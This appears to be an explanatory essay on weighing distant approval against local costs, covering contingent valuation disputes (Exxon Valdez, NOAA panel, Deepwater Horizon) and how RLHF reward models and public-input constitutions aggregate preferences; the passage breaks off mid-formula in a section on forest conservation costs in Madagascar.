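# Distant approval and local costs when AI systems aggregate human preferences

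## What is the conflict, and why does it arise for AI systems?

Preference aggregation means combining what many people want into a single decision. Voters do it in elections, economists do it in cost–benefit studies, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it when they train a system on the judgments of many people or let it choose on behalf of a group. In all of these settings, many people may approve of an outcome and lose almost nothing by it, while the few who live with it lose a great deal. The best-studied cases come from conservation. Millions of people care that forests, wolves and elephants exist, though most will never see one, while the farmers and herders nearby lose pasture, livestock or safety.

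In a hypothetical case, a government proposes to turn a forest into a reserve. Ten million households live far away on $60,000 a year each, and each would pay $2 a year to have the reserve. A thousand households live beside the forest on $1,000 a year each. They graze animals and cut wood there, and the reserve would cost each of them $500 a year. The distant households are distant endorsers, meaning they approve of an outcome elsewhere and bear little or none of its cost. The households beside the forest are local cost-bearers, meaning the outcome harms their income, safety or way of life.

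| | Distant endorsers | Local cost-bearers |
|---|---|---|
| Households | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Yearly income of each | $60,000 | $1,000 |
| Yearly gain or loss of each | +$2 | −$500 |
| Gain or loss as a share of income | 0.003% | 50% |
| Yearly total | +$20 million | −$0.5 million |

The reserve's total gains are 40 times its total losses in dollars, and it would win a vote by 10,000 to 1. Each local household's loss is 250 times each distant household's gain, or 15,000 times as a share of income. The $20 million would more than cover the local losses if someone collected it and paid the households that lost. These figures are all correct, but they do not settle whether the government should create the reserve.

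### Where the two dollars come from

The distant households take no timber from the forest and will never walk in it, so it isn't obvious that they gain anything. For a long time, American resource policy did not account for such a gain. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf, 2016) traces a split over wilderness to two men. Gifford Pinchot, an early head of the US forestry service, wanted land put to whatever use served the most people and treated love of wilderness as a private feeling. John Muir, who founded the Sierra Club, defended wilderness on spiritual grounds and wanted it kept out of such calculations.

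John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, began on Pinchot's side. In a 1958 book on river dams, he and Otto Eckstein treated the appeal of wild country as something outside economic efficiency. Krutilla reversed this in a 1967 article, "Conservation Reconsidered". He argued that a government deciding whether to dam a canyon must give up either the dam or the wild canyon. If losing the canyon makes some people feel poorer, their loss is a cost of the dam, just as the concrete is. Krutilla wrote that the survival of a unique place could be "a significant part of the real income of many individuals", and that people valued the "mere existence" of natural variety. Economists came to call this existence value, or passive-use value, which is the value a person places on something existing, apart from any use of it.

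Krutilla gave two more reasons for preservation in the article. Flooding a canyon is irreversible, while preserving it leaves the option of damming it later. He also expected the relative value of wild places to rise, because technology keeps providing substitutes for timber and fuel but none for a wild canyon.

Krutilla had in mind members of groups such as the Sierra Club, to whom the loss of a species caused real distress. An essay in the archive of Resources, the magazine of Krutilla's institute, defends minority tastes against majority ones. It argues that if an agency decides one site at a time and always chooses what the majority favours, every unusual landscape will eventually be lost. In the dispute over Hells Canyon, the gorge on the Snake River that Krutilla studied, the opponents of preservation were power companies and public agencies that wanted to build there. In the reserve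 example, the supporters of preservation are an overwhelming majority, ten million households with a mild wish, and the opponents are poor. Under Krutilla's reasoning, what those opponents give up still counts as a cost of preservation, but a small group that loses heavily gets no special protection.

### Willingness to pay and willingness to accept

Economists measure such gains and losses in two ways. Willingness to pay (WTP) is the most a person would give up to obtain an outcome. Willingness to accept (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for bearing an outcome. The $2 is a WTP. For the local households, the two measures could differ enormously. A family on $1,000 a year cannot offer more than $1,000 to stop the reserve, however much it dreads losing the forest, but its income does not limit how much it might demand before agreeing.

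Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, explains why such gaps are normal for a public good that everyone receives in the same amount. The gap is larger when things that money can buy are poor substitutes for the good, as they often are for a forest. It also grows because people tend to feel a loss more than an equal gain. Carson notes that WTA is the theoretically correct measure when somebody suffers a harm, such as an oil spill. By that standard, the $500 in the example may well be too low because it counts only lost income, but it stays at $500 here to keep the arithmetic simple.

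Market prices reveal very little about the value of a forest's continued existence, because nobody can stop a person from enjoying the knowledge that it stands, and one person's enjoyment takes nothing from anyone else's. Economists therefore use contingent valuation, a survey method in which they ask people what they would pay for a public good, or how they would vote on it at a stated price. In a careful version, the interviewer describes a problem, a government plan and a tax that everybody would owe if the plan went ahead. Researchers had run thousands of these studies in more than 130 countries by the time Carson wrote.

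The sums can be very large. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, Carson and others estimated that the American public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Other economists put the direct loss from cancelled recreation trips at $4 million. Nearly all of the $3 billion came from multiplying small amounts by a huge population, and the reserve's $20 million arises the same way. Carson, who helped design the Alaska study, defends the method, but researchers sponsored by Exxon concluded that it was unreliable.

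### How AI systems come to add up preferences

A chatbot ends up with a problem similar to that of a government planning a reserve because of how developers train it. They cannot write down every behaviour they want, but people can usually recognise a good answer, so developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Annotators read a prompt and two of the model's responses and pick the better one. The developers pool these choices and fit a reward model to them, a function that gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with.

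To get from choices to scores, developers most often use the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$, the probability that an annotator prefers $y$ is

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\right)}}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$. If two responses have equal scores, each wins half the time. If one scores 2.2 points higher, it wins about 90% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

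The model assumes that each response has one underlying quality, the same for everybody, and that people's choices are noisy readings of it. The formula doesn't include who made each choice. When two annotators disagree, the model treats the disagreement as chance, like a small difference between two measurements of the same wall. Halpern and colleagues observe that this works well for tasks on which people largely agree. The assumption is less natural when two reasonable annotators may simply differ, a possibility that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) acknowledges. The scores also have no fixed zero, so adding ten points to every response would leave all the predicted choices the same. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute amount of utility, or benefit to anyone.

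Suppose developers draw annotators at random from all the households in the example and ask them to compare an answer that recommends the reserve with one that opposes it. About 9,999 choices in 10,000 would favour the reserve, and the fitted gap between the two scores would be about 9.2. That gap reflects how often one answer beats the other, so a parent who stands to lose half the family's income counts the same as somebody who would pay $2. The dollar tally, despite its faults, did include the $500.

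Annotators are rarely a random sample of any population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on pooled labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors reflects an implicit aggregation rule rather than society's preferences.

Human preferences also reach AI systems through written rules. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot. Participants could vote on existing rules or add their own, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, by the count in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), and the organisers turned the results into a constitution of 75 clauses. *Collective Constitutional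 AI* (2024) reports that researchers then fine-tuned a language model on this constitution, the first such model to their knowledge. They insisted that anyone who runs such an exercise must state which public it covers. If that public is American adults, a herder who lives beside a forest in another country has no vote, even on a rule about forests. Participants can also be outvoted. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) identifies a kind of majority rule in the procedure, because the principles most participants chose govern the model even for users who reject them.

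In a broader exercise in 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible responses to each of a series of prompts. It then compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports about 80% agreement. Where people disagreed with the document, the company adopted some changes and deferred or rejected others. One limit OpenAI lists is that participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing its possible drawbacks in other respects. The rankings therefore don't show whether people would still approve of a behaviour after considering those drawbacks.

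So far, AI companies still make the final decisions. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own intentions for its Claude models and plays a crucial role in their training. But interest in public input continues. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment, and *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that drafters mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined, so that lasting disagreements stay visible in the text.

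The resemblance to the reserve is strongest where an AI system acts for a group. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user's AI agent interviews the user, remembers the answers and then joins debates while the user is away. The agents rank candidate statements, and a voting rule picks the winner. Users don't need to know about most of the debates their agents join. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with 746 human participants in which agents went further and divided a budget among four priorities.

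Anthis and colleagues chose a budget task because of an earlier trial with simulated people. When the agents only had to draft a policy statement, they always agreed in the earliest possible round. Persistent disagreement appeared once money for one priority had to come out of another. This is a small result from an artificial setting, but it fits the reserve example well, since in both cases people readily agree on a good thing when nobody has to say who must give something up for it.

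Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) state in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that as soon as an algorithm's decisions affect more than one person, somebody has to decide how to combine conflicting preferences. Their test data include people's views on who should receive donated kidneys and charitable food. Decisions about land could raise the same problem. *Power and accountability in reinforcement learning applications to environmental policy* (2022) describes proposals to use reinforcement learning to place protected areas and plan patrols against poachers, and *Beyond Expected Value* (2026) applies the technique to conservation planning. The placement work in the 2022 survey aims to maximise biodiversity, not to combine preferences, but a person still has to choose that aim, and households beside a protected forest have an obvious interest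 in who chooses it.

Those households may never use the system that affects them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) distinguishes between people who build, use or profit from AI and people affected by its deployment, but acknowledges that the groups overlap. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want collective decisions about AI to include everyone affected. They add that some groups' preferences may deserve more weight than others', and that the public should decide those weights democratically. In the example, deciding the weights democratically would return the question to an electorate in which the local households are one in ten thousand.

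### Three disagreements about the reserve

People who argue about the reserve may be disagreeing about quite different things.

One question is whether anybody has measured distant approval correctly. Households that tell an interviewer they would pay $2 a year might pay much less when the bill arrives. But the distant households still come out ahead in the dollar totals as long as the true average is above five cents a year, one-fortieth of the stated amount.

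Someone else may accept the $2 figure but deny that it should count, because the wish for a reserve is partly a wish about how a thousand other families use their land. Philosophers call this an external preference, meaning a preference about how other people live or what they receive, rather than about one's own life. Economists ask whether the distant households have standing, meaning that the decision-maker counts their gains and losses. If they don't, their $20 million is excluded, however good the survey was. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a related doubt about whether the preferences that AI developers collect and add up reflect people's welfare, or what is morally acceptable.

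The remaining disagreement is about how much distant approval should count, and a better survey could correct the $2 figure without settling it. Two dollars is about 18 minutes' income for a distant household and most of a day's income for a local one. Economists sometimes correct for this with a distributional weight, a multiplier that makes a dollar lost by a poor person count for more than a dollar gained by a rich one. In the example, a weight of 40 on local dollars would make the two sides equal. Other people reject adding up gains and losses and would set a limit on what any one family can lose.

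### How far the analogy goes

The conservation evidence is an analogy for AI. It comes from surveys, votes and the experience of people who live near wildlife, and it does not measure how any AI system behaves.

Some features of the conflict carry over from surveys and votes to AI preference data. An annotator who picks a response, like a survey respondent who ticks a box, loses nothing if the choice hurts somebody else. Some people have more at stake than others, but neither a vote nor a pairwise choice records how much more. People with little to lose also outnumber those with a lot to lose, so almost any method that counts everyone equally or samples at random will mostly reflect their preferences.

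Other features of the conservation cases may not apply to AI. People who read a chatbot's answer often bear its consequences, so the person who approves of an answer can also be the one it harms. A company can also let an assistant behave differently for different users, which OpenAI says it invests in doing, whereas a forest is either a reserve or it isn't. Default settings and rules that bind every user are closer to the forest. Developers can revise a rule, but nobody can restore a flooded canyon, so Krutilla's argument from irreversibility is weaker for AI. Still, the ability to reverse a decision does little for a family that has already lost a year's grazing. The people who lose from a rule in a model also seem harder to find than households beside a forest, which a government can locate on a map. They may live anywhere, and they may not know that the rule exists.

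## Can surveys measure how much distant people care?

In the reserve example, a government that wants to know what the forest is worth to distant households has to ask them. Economists have long disagreed about how far to trust the answers, and the dispute began to matter to courts and oil companies after an oil spill in 1989.

### The Exxon Valdez survey

On 24 March 1989 the Exxon Valdez struck a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. The State of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation study because it wanted to claim damages for the loss to the whole American public, most of whom had never been near the Sound. *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (Carson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) describes how the researchers spent 18 months developing the questionnaire, using focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys. Professional interviewers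 then visited a random sample of homes across the United States and completed 1,043 interviews, a response rate of 75%.

Interviews took about 40 minutes, and interviewers spent nearly half of that time explaining the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat. Under the plan, two Coast Guard ships would escort each tanker through the Sound. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent a one-time federal tax of $10, $30, $60 or $120, and the interviewer asked whether they would vote for the plan if their household had to pay that amount. Support fell from 67% at $10 to 34% at $120. The researchers worked out willingness to pay (WTP) from how support fell as the tax rose and from a follow-up question at a second price, so respondents never had to name a price themselves.

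When in doubt, the researchers picked the option that would lower the result. They showed no photographs of oiled birds and counted "not sure" as a no. They also used the median for their main estimate, multiplying the roughly $30 that the median household would pay by the number of English-speaking households in the country to get $2.8 billion. A cautious estimate of the mean, $53.60, gives $4.87 billion, and a mean taken from a fitted curve gives $7.19 billion. All three totals come from the same interviews, so the choice of average alone can change the result by a factor of more than 2.5.

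The lowest of these totals was roughly 700 times the estimate of about $4 million for lost recreation. A polluter could therefore owe millions or billions, depending on whether a court would accept existence value and a survey as the measure of it. In 1989 a federal appeals court ruled, in *Ohio v. Department of the Interior*, that passive-use losses could count as damages under American pollution law. It also rejected regulations that ranked contingent valuation below every other method. No judge ever ruled on the Alaska survey, because Exxon settled for $1 billion in damages, on top of the more than $2 billion it spent on response and restoration. The Coast Guard later introduced a prevention programme much like the one in the questionnaire.

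In the spill case, unlike the reserve example, distant and local people were on the same side, because Alaskan fishermen, who had their own private claims, also wanted to prevent another spill. If the survey overstated what the public would pay, an oil company stood to lose, whereas an overstatement in the reserve example would hurt families who live on $1,000 a year.

### What the 1993 panel required

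Exxon funded its own research, which was critical of the method, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the new rules on oil damage, had to decide whom to believe. It appointed a panel of six social scientists led by the Nobel laureate economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, concluded that such surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process". They did not think a court should simply adopt the resulting number, because they expected hypothetical questions to overstate willingness to pay and knew of no mechanical correction.

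The panel attached conditions to its approval. Researchers should draw a random sample, interview people in person, and put the question as a vote on a tax. They should describe the programme accurately and remind people of similar places that remain undamaged and of other things their money could buy. When choosing between designs, they should take the option that produced a lower value. The panel also put the burden of proof on whoever ran the survey. It would call the findings unreliable if many people refused to answer, if respondents did not understand the task or believe the scenario, if nobody had asked them to explain their votes, or if their answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

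Arrow and colleagues agreed that willingness to accept (WTA) was the correct measure of a loss, but the panel cautiously recommended asking about willingness to pay (WTP) because people tend to exaggerate the compensation they need. That choice protects a company facing a lawsuit, but it would work badly for the households beside the forest. They can afford to pay very little, so measuring their WTP would hide most of the harm.

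### Do people pay more to save more?

A person who values birds should usually pay more to save a larger number of them. Scope insensitivity means that stated values barely change when the amount of the good changes greatly. The standard example is *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), a study that Exxon commissioned. Recruiters stopped shoppers at two malls in Georgia and gave them a questionnaire about waterfowl that die in ponds of waste oil. Some shoppers read that nets over the ponds would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. Each wrote down the most they would pay for the nets.

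The average answers in the three groups were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. The number of birds rose a hundredfold from the first group to the third, so the average per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. Each group supplied about 285 usable answers, which varied so widely that the researchers could easily have missed a 25% increase in the average, but they were very unlikely to have missed a doubling.

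The questionnaire also described the deaths as a share of the bird population, giving "much less than 1%" for 2,000 birds, "less than 1%" for 20,000 and "about 2%" for 200,000. Carson argues that many professional ecologists would have treated all three as much the same problem. He reports that Michael Hanemann repeated the study in a mall, telling one group that 1% of the birds would die and another that 10% would, and found a sizeable difference in willingness to pay. The NOAA panel knew of the objection about wording and still thought the original result raised serious questions.

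Carson's objection weakens the bird study as proof that people cannot respond to scale. It also means that whoever writes the question has considerable influence over the answer. "Two hundred thousand dead birds" and "2% of a population" can describe the same event, and the bird study suggests that respondents may value it very differently depending on which description they notice.

Better surveys have been more sensitive to the size of the benefit. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1996), in *Was the NOAA Panel Correct about Contingent Valuation?*, ran what they describe as the first study to follow the panel's guidelines and include a formal scope test. They asked Californians to vote on a plan to speed up the recovery of wildlife from chemical pollution off Los Angeles. One group heard that two fish species and two bird species would recover in 5 years instead of 50. Another heard only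 about the fish, which would recover in 5 years instead of 15. At a tax of $10, 56% voted for the larger plan and 36% for the smaller. The estimated average willingness to pay was $63.24 for the larger plan and $34.02 for the smaller.

By 1997 Carson had found 30 split-sample tests in which people were willing to pay more for a larger amount of a good. These results rule out the claim that every contingent valuation survey is insensitive to scale, but they don't establish how much more people should be willing to pay. The larger Californian plan covered twice as many species and saved four and a half times as many years of waiting, yet its estimated value was less than twice as high. Economic theory doesn't require values to rise in proportion, since each additional amount of a good is usually worth less than the one before. Carson adds that some people want a few more wolves but not a lot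 more. In 2016 the two camps were still arguing over what counts as an adequate response (Chapman, Bishop and colleagues, *On the adequacy of scope test results*, 2016).

### Do separate answers add up?

Daniel Kahneman found in 1986 that people would pay only slightly more to clean up all the lakes in Ontario than to clean up the lakes in one region. Economists call this embedding. The value of a good seems to depend on whether people consider it alone or as part of a larger package. An adding-up test checks for the problem directly. For two reserves, A and B, consistent answers should satisfy

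$$\text{WTP}(A) + \text{WTP}(B \mid A) = \text{WTP}(A \text{ and } B)$$

where $\text{WTP}(B \mid A)$ is what a person would pay for B after already getting and paying for A. Somebody who would pay $2 for A, and then another $1 for B, should pay $3 for the pair. If separate groups give average answers of $2, $1 and $2, something has gone wrong.

Diamond and Hausman (1994) considered this the decisive test and wrote that, as far as they knew, contingent valuation surveys had failed it every time anyone tried it. Carson replies that the test is nearly impossible to run fairly, because respondents must imagine that they already own A and have paid for it before they can value B. He also points to an experiment in which students failed the test with coffee and pizza, which they bought all the time. That is a fair defence of survey respondents against the charge of being unusually irrational,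 but a government that adds up their separate answers will still get the wrong total, even if people make the same mistake with everyday purchases.

The NOAA panel warned that a household may sincerely say it would pay $50, or even $5, to prevent one kind of environmental damage, but there are so many kinds that the total could take up a large part of its income or even exceed it. In the reserve example, 3,000 separate causes at $2 each would cost a distant household $6,000 a year, a tenth of its income. A household that would say yes to each of the 3,000 questions has not thereby agreed to pay that total.

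Carson accepts that order matters and says economic theory predicts it. As a household pays for each cause, it has less money left for the next, and a second reserve is partly a substitute for the first. People therefore tend to value a good more highly when it appears earlier in the list. This gives whoever sets the order power over the results, in a survey as in a parliament. Order also matters when developers ask people to approve rules for an AI system one at a time, because people may approve each rule but object to the combined burden. OpenAI used this approach when it asked participants to judge each behaviour in isolation.

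### Do people pay what they say?

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Researchers can measure it only where they can arrange a real payment, and the early results that Arrow and colleagues reviewed were mixed.

In Norway, people who said they would pay to join an environmental organisation were much less willing when offered an actual membership. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to keep water flowing in two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked a similar group for the money on the spot. More people promised to give than gave, but those who gave handed over about as much as the others had promised. Critics who reanalysed a study of strawberries, an ordinary market good, found that people had overstated how much they would buy by up to 50% at some prices, though the study had first seemed to show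 no gap. Three experiments with deer-hunting permits in Wisconsin found overstatements of 25%, 33% and zero.

Later work suggests that the typical gap is moderate. Carson cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and colleagues, in which the median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35. The mean was higher because of a few very large outliers. Dividing by the median ratio would cut the distant households' $2 to about $1.48 and their total from $20 million to $14.8 million, still nearly 30 times the local loss.

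Carson doubts that even the 1.35 applies to a good survey. In many of the experiments, one group heard repeatedly that its answers would have no effect. In a careful survey, people learn that the government may act on the results and will tax everyone if it does. He argues that this gives them good reason to answer as they would vote. People answering a charity survey have no such reason, since anyone who wants the cause to succeed can say yes now to encourage the fundraisers and decline to give later.

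He also compared contingent valuation with estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travel to fish or how much more they pay for a house near a park. Across 616 comparisons from 83 studies, the survey estimates averaged 0.89 times the behavioural ones. Carson acknowledges that journals appear to have favoured studies in which the two estimates either matched or differed enormously. A bigger limitation here is that fishing trips and house prices reflect the value of using a place. Nobody can run the same check on the value a person in Ohio places on a forest she will never see, and the NOAA panel thought outside confirmation of such values was usually impossible.

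The nearest substitute is a real ballot on a similar question. Carson reports that in the few American cases where researchers could compare a survey with a vote on nearly identical wording, the survey predicted the result well. When the researchers counted "don't know" as a no, the surveys tended to understate support. This is encouraging for surveys that look like ballots, but it is much weaker evidence about quick online polls, which have no tax attached.

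### Approval as a good feeling

People often enjoy having given to charity, apart from what the charity does with the money. Economists call this warm glow. Critics of contingent valuation, including Diamond and Hausman, observed that answers to open questions about WTP resembled donations, with many zeros and some sizeable sums. They concluded that the answers partly reflected what respondents would pay to feel they had done something praiseworthy. The NOAA panel wrote that, if so, the answers should count as signs of approval for the programme and not as reliable estimates of WTP.

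Warm glow would explain the bird study neatly, because a person can feel just as good about saving 2,000 birds as about saving 200,000. A simple way to write the idea is

$$\text{stated WTP} = w + v(q)$$

where $w$ is the value of the good feeling and $v(q)$ is the value of the amount $q$ actually protected. If $v(q)$ were always zero, nobody would pay more for a larger programme, and the Californian results show that many people do. But a scope test cannot reveal how much of the smaller amount was warm glow, since $w$ is in both figures and disappears when researchers subtract one from the other. The $34.02 for the two fish species could be mostly $w$ or mostly $v(q)$.

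Whether respondents vote to impress the interviewer is easier to test. In 1993 Carson and colleagues repeated the Exxon Valdez survey with new respondents, some of whom marked a paper ballot and put it in a sealed box so that the interviewer never saw their vote. Secrecy made no significant difference. Average WTP in the repeat was $52.81, compared with $52.80 two years earlier, which makes it slightly lower after inflation. The results are impressively consistent, but a repeated survey can reproduce the same error. A secret ballot also doesn't remove the private satisfaction of voting for something good.

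The size of $w$ matters a great deal for the reserve, because a distant household that mainly wants to feel it has done good could get the same feeling from another cause, including one that takes nothing from a herder. Its $2 may be sincere and still be a poor reason to prefer this reserve.

### Is no number better than a bad one?

In 1994 Jerry Hausman thought contingent valuation was dubious, while his co-author Peter Diamond thought it was hopeless. After another 18 years of research, Hausman (2012) agreed with Diamond. He argued that people overstate what they would pay, that willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA) differ enormously, and that the embedding problem remains unsolved. Hausman would have experts set the values instead, and the OECD quotes his conclusion that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number".

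Carson published his defence in the same issue. He argues that an agency without an estimate of existence value tends either to treat it as zero, which is almost certainly wrong when many people care about a place, or to ban a project outright, which treats the value as unlimited. He doesn't find the gap between WTP and WTA suspicious, since theory predicts it for public goods and one review found gaps of similar size where real money changed hands.

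Timothy Haab and co-authors answered Hausman in *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013). Whitehead (2013), a co-author, summarised their argument that hypothetical bias raises questions about incentives that further surveys can help to answer, that the gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept is a problem for cost–benefit analysis in general, and that most studies pass a scope test. The team saw little support for treating the adding-up test as decisive. They said they were not trying to persuade anyone that the debate was over.

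Few of the main participants on either side of the dispute were financially disinterested, though that doesn't make their data wrong. Exxon financed the bird study, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys* lists Diamond, Hausman, Desvousges and Kahneman among those who testified to the NOAA panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies. Carson discloses decades of work for government agencies, including on the Exxon Valdez damage claim.

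Hausman and the other critics have shown that a casual survey can produce a large number with almost no relation to how much of the good is on offer, that people often promise more than they give, and that it isn't safe to add separate answers together. Carson and his allies have shown that carefully run surveys give repeatable results, with fewer people voting yes as the price rises and more voting yes as the benefit grows. A good measurement must meet these conditions, but a survey could meet all of them and still put every value twice as high as it should be, and nobody has an independent way to check this for existence value.

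Hausman prefers experts to surveys, but an expert who sets the value of a distant forest has no better evidence of how much people care. Carson's evidence seems strong enough to reject a value of zero for distant approval, but not to treat $20 million as a measured fact like lost grazing.

### The Deepwater Horizon survey

The most ambitious attempt to answer the critics followed the 2010 blowout of a BP oil well in the Gulf of Mexico, which released about 134 million gallons. Researchers working for the American government spent more than three years designing a survey. Between October 2013 and July 2014, nearly 150 interviewers questioned 3,656 adults face to face. They described the damage and said that another spill would happen within 15 years unless the government acted. They then asked each person to vote on a prevention programme that would cost their household a one-time tax. A letter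 from the Department of Commerce had told each household that the study mattered for policy.

The survey included a scope test. Some respondents heard about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, while others also heard about harm to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young turtles.

| One-time tax | Voted yes, smaller set of injuries | Voted yes, larger set of injuries |
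|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

Support fell at every step up in price, and at each price more people voted to prevent the larger set of injuries. To turn votes into money, the researchers used a cautious rule that gives each person the lowest WTP consistent with the votes. If $S_j$ is the share who vote yes at tax $t_j$, then

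$$\text{lower-bound mean} = \sum_{j} t_j \,(S_j - S_{j+1})$$

with nobody assumed to pay more than the highest tax on offer. People who would pay $65 but not $135, for instance, count as $65. The result was $136 for the smaller set of injuries and $153 for the larger. Multiplied by 112.6 million households, the $153 gives the $17.2 billion that Kiderra (2017), in *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion*, announced. BP's settlement in 2016 included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the details of how the parties reached that sum are confidential.

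The survey narrowly passed its scope test. Adding dolphins, corals, turtles and the rest raised the average by $17, or about 12%, and that difference is a little less than twice its standard error. The response rate was 48%, well below the Alaska survey's 75%, although the researchers adjusted for this and sent a shorter questionnaire to households they had missed.

The votes also show how unevenly people care. Under the cautious rule, the 28% who accepted a tax of $435 account for about $122 of the $153 average. The median household would have paid between $15 and $65, so the method behind the $2.8 billion Exxon Valdez estimate, which used the median, would have produced less than $7.4 billion here. At a tax of $135, the programme would have lost the vote by 38 to 62 even though the average WTP was higher, so adding up values and counting votes could lead to opposite decisions.

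### What follows for cheap approval data

AI developers rarely spend three years on a questionnaire. They collect ratings, rankings and choices between pairs of answers, usually without asking people to pay anything for what they prefer. This is like holding the Deepwater Horizon vote with a tax of zero. Everyone who likes the idea of clean water would vote yes, including the minority who would pay $435 for it, and the votes would not show who was in that minority.

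Better design would fix part of this. Developers can state what people would have to give up for an outcome, and which people. They can offer alternatives, make respondents choose among several proposals, and vary the size of the benefit between groups of respondents to see whether the answers change. They can also keep the answers private and tell people truthfully how the results will affect a decision. Surveys that took such steps generally performed better than the mall questionnaire, and a text interface makes most of the steps easy.

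Developers can use language models to simulate thousands of survey respondents at very little cost, giving each one an income, an address and a livelihood. But every answer is hypothetical, because a simulated household pays no tax and loses no pasture. The simulated people in the trial by Anthis and colleagues agreed quickly, which would be unlikely among people whose own grazing land was at stake. Researchers can check simulated answers against a real survey, but for existence value, the accuracy of that survey is also in doubt. A model that copied human answers perfectly would also copy their hypothetical bias and warm glow.

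Nor do more respondents, human or simulated, cure a shared bias. Suppose a developer questions $n$ people, and that each overstates WTP by an average of $b$ dollars, with random variation $s$ around that. When the developer scales the average up to a population of $N$, the typical error in the total is

$$N b \;\pm\; \frac{N s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Random error shrinks as the sample grows. If answers about the reserve vary by about $5, 1,000 interviews leave an uncertainty of $1.6 million in the distant total, and 100,000 interviews reduce it to $160,000. A larger sample doesn't reduce bias. If ten million distant households each overstate their value by ten cents out of politeness, they add $1 million to the reserve's estimated benefit, twice the entire loss of the people who live beside it. The survey would then favour creating the reserve even if the distant households cared nothing for this particular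 forest. The same ten-cent error among the thousand local households would change their total by $100.

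## What does conservation cost local people, and does compensation reach them?

In the reserve example, each household beside the forest loses half its income. Studies of protected forests in Madagascar suggest that losses of that size occur, although the estimates vary widely and some evidence from other countries suggests otherwise.

### A choice between money and land

The Ankeniheny-Zahamena Corridor is a 382,000-hectare belt of rainforest in eastern Madagascar. The government gave it temporary protection in 2006 and permanent protection in 2015. It is a pilot project for REDD+, an international programme to cut carbon emissions by keeping forests standing. More than 60,000 people live in the villages around it. Most practise swidden farming, clearing and burning a patch of forest, growing crops there and later leaving the land to recover. The median household has enough to eat for seven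 months of the year and owns livestock equivalent to five chickens.

Poudyal, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Who bears the cost of forest conservation?*, estimated what such families lose when they can no longer clear forest. They ran a choice experiment, a survey in which people choose between packages and researchers infer from their choices how much they value each part. The 453 households lived at four sites, two beside the new protected area and two beside older national parks. Each respondent made six choices among three options. In one option, which never changed, the government would lift protection and the household would get no help. The other two varied in the sum of money offered, the number of yearly instalments, whether the household got support for growing rice, and whether it could clear as much forest as it liked, one hectare, or none.

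The cost of strict protection is then

$$\text{cost} = \frac{|\beta_{\text{protection}}|}{\beta_{\text{money}}}$$

where $\beta_{\text{protection}}$ measures how strongly a ban on clearing puts people off a package and $\beta_{\text{money}}$ measures how strongly an extra dollar attracts them. If the ban deters people as much as $2,000 attracts them, it costs them $2,000. Nobody had to admit to clearing forest, which is illegal and has put some farmers in prison.

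The researchers had tested questions about willingness to pay (WTP) and willingness to accept (WTA), and found that WTA worked much better. Families regard the forest as theirs by custom, so fewer of them objected to being asked what compensation they would accept than to being asked what they would pay for it. They also have very little to pay with.

The median cost was $2,375 per household, as a single sum covering all future losses. To compare this with yearly income, Poudyal and colleagues spread it over 60 years:

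$$a = \frac{C\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-60}}$$

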